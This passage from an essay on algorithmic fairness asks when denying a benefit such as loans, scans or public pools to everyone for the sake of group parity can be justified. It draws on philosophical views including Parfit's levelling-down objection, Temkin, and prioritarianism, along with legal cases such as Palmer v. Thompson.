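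The second term penalises a gap, so it can cause levelling down just as the egalitarian penalty of Valdrighi and colleagues does. The first term can prevent this if it counts the value of the benefit to the people who receive it. In the lending example, suppose the policymaker adds an amount $v$ for every loan, whichever group receives it. A loan to a strong applicant in A paired with a loan to B is then worth

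$$0.5-1+2v,$$

which is positive when $v$ exceeds 0.25. A policymaker who thinks a loan is worth more than £25 to the borrower would therefore rather make 40 loans in each group than refuse everyone, however heavily they penalise the gap. Parity leads to denial in this example partly because the original reward counts the lender's profit and leaves out the borrowers.

A fairness rule that considers people's welfare can still allow a benefit to be denied to everyone if it only compares groups. Patty and Penn (2023), in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, study *envy freeness*, which holds when nobody awaiting a decision would rather belong to another group. A lender that refuses everyone satisfies this rule because changing groups would help no one.

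### Who sets the terms?

Any change to the reward requires someone to choose the legitimate features or the weights. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues note that people may be unwilling to say openly how much they would give up for equality between races. Some methods instead ask people to choose between pairs of realistic outcomes and infer the weights from their choices. Someone must still decide whom to ask, and the wide disagreement in the survey suggests that this decision would affect the weights.

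The choice of options can matter as much as the weights. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues point out that discouraging judges from issuing arrest warrants for missed court dates may be a simpler and more effective way to keep people out of jail than providing rides. An agency that only weighs rides against equal spending would not arrive at that policy, whatever weights it chose.

Placing a weight on equal spending also doesn't guarantee equality. In simulations where the agency had to learn which clients benefited from rides or travel vouchers, one learning method with no such weight spent $3.36 less per Vietnamese client than the overall average of $5. With a mild weight, it still spent $2.21 less. A regulator who requires equal shares needs a constraint, perhaps combined with a bonus large enough to prevent total denial.

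### Legal limits on using group membership

A bonus for lending to a particular race or sex may be unlawful. American banks have run special purpose credit programmes for underserved communities, and federal guidance from 2022 encouraged them. Volkova (2026, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*) reported that seven agencies rescinded that guidance in August 2026. Place (2026, *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*) reported that new guidance forbade the programmes and that some banks had already ended theirs.

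The courts may yet change related rules. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes a lawsuit that two organisations filed in October against the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. They are challenging its decision to remove or narrow protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. (The announcement comes from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them.)

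Where the law forbids using race, Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that policymakers may be able to use location or income. A bonus based on either would be less precise. Suppose 80 of B's applicants live in one district, along with 20 of A's, eight of whom are strong applicants. If the lender receives a bonus of 1.1 for each loan in that district, it approves the 80 applicants from B who live there but not the 20 from B who live elsewhere. It also collects the bonus on loans to the eight strong applicants from A, which it would have made anyway.

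A ban on using group membership can also prevent a decision-maker from correcting biased data. In the college example, grades understate one group's ability by five points and overstate the other's by five. The college can remove this bias only if it knows who belongs to which group. Without that information, it must rely on the uncorrected grades. Its reward is still fair by the value-of-information test, but Jørgensen and colleagues consider the resulting policy unacceptable and recommend collecting better data.

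### A fair reward with useless data

Their hair-length example is an extreme case of this problem. An employer is hiring for physically demanding work but knows only the length of each applicant's hair. Group membership affects both strength and hair length, so hair length helps to predict strength. If strength is the essential feature, a reward equal to the strength of the people hired is fair. The employer's best policy is then to hire by hair length, so an applicant could lose the job by having a haircut before the interview.

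The employer could decide that strength is not a legitimate feature and subtract each group's average strength from the reward. Hair length would then no longer help predict the reward, because in this example it predicts strength only through group membership. The expected reward for hiring any applicant would be zero, leaving the employer with constant policies, such as hiring at random or hiring nobody. If each new employee cost it anything, it would do best to hire nobody, so changing the reward would again deny everyone a job. A strength test would instead let the employer hire people who can do the work.

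## Can withholding a benefit from everyone be justified?

Withholding a benefit from everyone can sometimes be justified, but equality alone is rarely enough. Suppose a regulator must choose between a lender that makes 40 loans in group A and none in group B, and a lender that makes no loans. Choosing the second lender helps no one in B. Someone who defends that choice must show either that equality has value even when it helps no one, or that refusing people loans does some good that the number of loans doesn't measure.

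### The levelling-down objection

Parfit uses the name *telic egalitarians* for people who think that inequality is bad in itself. They believe that it makes an outcome worse in one respect, whether or not it also causes envy, conflict or other harm. The levelling-down objection starts from this belief and derives something hard to accept:

1. Inequality is bad in itself.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance makes the outcome better in one respect, however it disappears.
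3. Inequality can disappear because the better-off lose what they have and nobody gains.
4. So a loss of this kind makes the outcome better in one respect.

People who raise the objection find the conclusion incredible, so they reject the first premise. In one of Parfit's examples, some people can see and others are blind. If everyone who could see went blind, this inequality would disappear. A telic egalitarian must therefore say that the change would be in one way good, even though it wouldn't help those who were already blind.

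The usual reply is to accept the conclusion but say that other things matter more. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they can think universal blindness would be better in one respect but much worse overall. Parfit assigns numbers to people's well-being to show that this position has some content.

| Outcome | Half the people | The other half |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 100 | 100 |
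| Unequal, and worse for no one | 100 | 200 |
| Unequal, and worse for some | 70 | 200 |

*Moderate egalitarians* prefer the second outcome to the first, because the gain to half the people outweighs the inequality. They can still prefer the first outcome to the third, even though in the third the better-off half would gain 100 each and the others would lose only 30. *Strong egalitarians* think that inequality can make an outcome worse overall even when it is worse for no one, so they might prefer the first outcome to the second. If loans are good for borrowers, a moderate would prefer lending to A over lending to nobody, and only a strong egalitarian could favour refusing everyone for the sake of equality.

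Parfit (2012) argues in *Another Defence of the Priority View* that the reply does not fully answer the objection. A moral theory can rank outcomes correctly and still be wrong about which facts count in their favour. If universal blindness is not better in any way, telic egalitarians are mistaken to count its equality as even a small gain.

### Can an outcome be better if it is better for no one?

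In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, the philosopher Larry Temkin traces the objection's appeal to the principle that one situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. He calls this principle the Slogan.

Temkin argues that the Slogan is false. He compares two afterlives. In the first, saints fare better than mass murderers, as they deserve. In the second, the saints fare just as well as in the first, but the murderers fare better than the saints. The second is worse for nobody, yet many people would think it less just. If injustice can make an outcome worse without being worse for anyone, perhaps inequality can too. The philosopher John Broome replies that the injustice is bad for the saints. Temkin answers that the saints might know nothing about the murderers, or might even be glad for them.

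Parfit responds that the objection doesn't depend on the Slogan. Someone can believe that keeping a promise is good even when it benefits no one, and still see nothing good in making everyone equally badly off. This reply avoids Temkin's counterexample, but the objection then depends on a direct judgement about levelling down, which Temkin doesn't share. He thinks a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than one where everyone is, though he also thinks blinding people would be wrong. "Equality is not all that matters," he writes. "But it matters some." Parfit thinks the objection has great force but is not decisive.

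A regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because both philosophers would reject levelling down in a case like the blindness example. The dispute is also about well-being, whereas demographic parity compares approval rates. If A's members are poorer than B's, taking away A's loans closes the gap in approvals but probably widens the gap in well-being. Even someone who values equality in itself might then see nothing good in the deny-all policy.

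### Priority for the worse off

Egalitarians can avoid the objection by treating equality as a matter of how we should act, not of which outcomes are good. Parfit notes that people who take this view can believe that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down.

Another is *prioritarianism*, which Parfit calls the Priority View. Prioritarians believe that benefiting people matters more the worse off those people are, but they don't object to inequality in itself. Parfit compares the worse-off to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down.

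Prioritarians can support a lot of redistribution. Suppose half of a population is at 100 and half at 200, and a policy would put everyone at 140. The worse-off would gain 40 each and the better-off would lose 60 each. A prioritarian supports the policy if each unit gained counts more than 1.5 times as much as each unit lost. But if the policy would put everyone at 100, the better-off would lose 100 each, and no amount of extra weight on the worse-off's gains could justify that, because they would gain nothing. Similarly, a prioritarian might take 20 loans from A to give 20 to B, but would not take 40 from A to give none to B.

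The maximin rule considers only the worst-off group, so it does not settle this case. B gets no loans whether the lender serves A or nobody, and the rule therefore ranks the two policies equally. Parfit finds the same problem in John Rawls, whose writings imply at different points that benefiting the better-off without harming the worse-off is bad, neutral and good. Parfit thinks Rawls's main arguments support the view that it is good. A regulator who uses maximin can reach the same view by adding a second step, which is to do the best for the next worst-off group once the worst-off group is doing as well as possible.

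### Strict equality by default

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that many designers of fair algorithms act as though equality were all that mattered, without having decided that it is. A typical fairness measure captures only the gap between groups. The designer looks for the most accurate system with a small enough gap, and does not have to check how each group fares. Changing borderline decisions, where the system is least confident, closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy, so the designer changes some of them in both groups, in favour of one group and against the other.

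Mittelstadt and colleagues used the Adult census data to test whether the second group's losses were necessary. On this data, a system without a fairness constraint gives positive decisions to women much less often than to men. Demographic parity raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. The researchers then raised the women's rate by the same amount without lowering the men's, and the system was more accurate than under parity. The men's losses had therefore closed the gap but had not otherwise helped the women. This was possible because the total number of positive decisions was not limited.

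Their proposed remedy is to set a minimum acceptable rate for each group, one of the designs compared earlier. Suppose the designers of their imaginary lung cancer system from the first section have already accepted as many false alarms as they can. The system catches 80% of future cancers among white patients and 70% among Black patients. To equalise these rates, the designers would have to let it miss ten more of every hundred cancers among white patients. With a minimum of 70%, they would have no reason to do that. Raising the minimum to 75% would force them to catch more cancers among Black patients, perhaps by collecting better data.

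The minimum doesn't settle what to do about any remaining gap, and somebody still has to choose its level. Mittelstadt and colleagues think this choice should depend on what each kind of error does to people. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary scan. Doctors treat people for rabies even after a negative test, because being wrong would do so much harm, so a case the test misses matters less.

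### The swimming pools of Jackson

Denying a benefit to everyone can also be an insult. In 1962, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, ran four swimming pools for white people and one for Black people. After a federal court ruled against segregation in the city's recreational facilities, the city opened its parks, golf courses and zoo to everyone. But it closed four of the pools and gave up its lease on the fifth, which the YMCA kept running for white people only. Black residents sued to have the pools reopened, and in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) the US Supreme Court ruled against them by five votes to four.

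Justice Black wrote for the majority that the city had no duty to run swimming pools and had closed them to Black and white people alike. He acknowledged some evidence of opposition to integration, but also substantial evidence that the council thought integrated pools would be unsafe and uneconomic. In any case, he wrote, courts should not strike down a law solely because of the motives of the people who voted for it.

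Justice White argued in dissent that the closures expressed an official policy that Black people were unfit to associate with white people. He cited a newspaper report in which the mayor promised that "we are not going to have any intermingling" at the pools. He also noted that three of the pools had together lost about $11,700 a year before they closed, and that the city had kept prices low to serve as many people as possible.

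The city satisfied demographic parity because it offered pools to nobody. But white residents could still swim at the YMCA, while the only former city pool open to Black residents belonged to a college and served its students and their guests. Withdrawing a public service from everyone can hurt one group more than another when people have unequal access to substitutes.

Eisenberg (1986), in *Palmer v. Thompson*, notes that two later Supreme Court decisions, in 1976 and 1977, undermined the view that motive is irrelevant. Jackson also differs in motive from the lender in the example, who refuses everyone because every permitted way of lending loses money. Both would report a gap of zero, so an auditor needs to ask why the benefit disappeared and what it would have cost to keep it.

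Even when it expresses no contempt, taking a benefit away from everyone may harm the people who asked for equal treatment. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe an American student whose school excluded her from an honour society because of her pregnancy, marital status and living situation. She sued the school district and won. The district then cancelled the ceremony and left the programme, so she gained nothing and her classmates lost their places too.

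### Harm, pressure and relative advantage

Refusing applicants a loan can be good for them if the loan would have harmed them. Goethals, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *Resource-Constrained Fairness*, note that a failed loan can bankrupt the customer as well as the lender. In an earlier example, defaults did so much damage that loans to applicants in B lowered their credit scores by 15 points on average. Loans to strong applicants in A would still raise their scores by about 53 points on average, because 90% of them repay. Preventing harm is therefore a reason to refuse B's applicants, but not the 40 strong applicants in A. If every loan were harmful, the lender should refuse everyone, but this would not be levelling down because it would leave nobody worse off.

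Withholding a benefit can also put pressure on whoever provides it. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that developers could delay a system that works badly for a disadvantaged group, or even make it worse for the advantaged group, until its owner agrees to improve it. The owner would lose the most if the advantaged group included most of its customers. Jørgensen and colleagues remark that admitting nobody might encourage their college with uneven grades to collect better data.

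In the lending example, better data could let the lender make 40 profitable loans in each group every year. If a one-year ban led the lender to collect that data, A would lose 40 loans that year and B would gain 40 in every later year. Over several years B gains, so this is not levelling down. If the lender closed instead, or if B's applicants really were alike, A would lose its loans without any gain to B. A ban on a cancer screening system could lead to deaths even if it eventually produced a better system.

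Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Benton County, Oregon, where officials stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone during a legal dispute over whether same-sex couples could marry. They quote the legal scholar Deborah Brake, who stresses that the suspension was temporary, that it was meant to bring marriage to same-sex couples sooner, and that gay and lesbian residents understood it that way. Jackson, by contrast, closed its pools permanently, and the people it had excluded sued to reopen them.

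Some benefits are *positional*, meaning their value depends on how much other people have. Suppose 100 college places go to the applicants with the highest exam scores, and two equally able groups each have 100 applicants. Only group A can get coaching, and it wins 60 of the places. If the college bans coaching, each group can expect 50. B then gains ten places, and applicants only wanted coaching to win a place. The ban is levelling down only if we count coaching itself as the benefit, because A loses it and B still gets none.

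This argument is strongest when the benefit is useful only for competing with others. A loan is partly that kind of benefit if borrowers from both groups are bidding for the same houses, but hardly at all if it pays for an operation. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an entrenched advantage can sometimes justify levelling down, but they think the argument is usually inappropriate for benefits such as accurate cancer screening, which don't lose their value when other people have them too.

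### When there is not enough for everyone

The levelling-down objection doesn't apply if one group receives what the other loses. Suppose a hospital can divide 100 scans between two groups, each with 50 patients who have cancer, and half of the scans in either group find a patient with cancer.

| Scans for A | Scans for B | Cancers found in A | Cancers found in B | Unused scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
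| 60 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Moving from the first row to the second redistributes 10 scans from A to B. Moving from the first row to the third is levelling down, because A loses 20 scans and nobody receives them.

Doing the best for the worst-off group leads to equality here, as often happens when the total is fixed. Goethals and colleagues prove this, assuming that scanning more people in a group always finds more of its cancers. The hospital would also use every scan, which rules out the third row.

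They also find that equality usually reduces the overall benefit least when resources are very scarce or plentiful. The hospital can change only a few decisions if it has very few scans, and if it has many, it will already be scanning most of the likely cases in both groups.

Some scarce benefits can't be divided equally. Suppose there is enough medicine for either one patient or two others, and all three have equally strong claims. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that on John Broome's theory, fairness requires satisfying equal claims equally, so the only fair option is to give nobody the medicine. Few people would throw the medicine away, which suggests that fairness in this sense can't be the only consideration. Parfit mentions a lottery as a fair way to allocate something indivisible. A lottery gives people equal chances and still lets someone use the medicine.

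Goethals and colleagues point out that banks have limited funds in any given period, so loans can be scarce too. If the lender in the example had a fixed amount that it had to lend, each loan it refused in A would fund one in B. But it refuses everyone because the permitted loans lose money, not because it has run out, so its refusals in A do nothing for B. It might lend the money in another town instead. Borrowers there would gain, but neither the people in A who lost their loans nor anyone in B would be better off.
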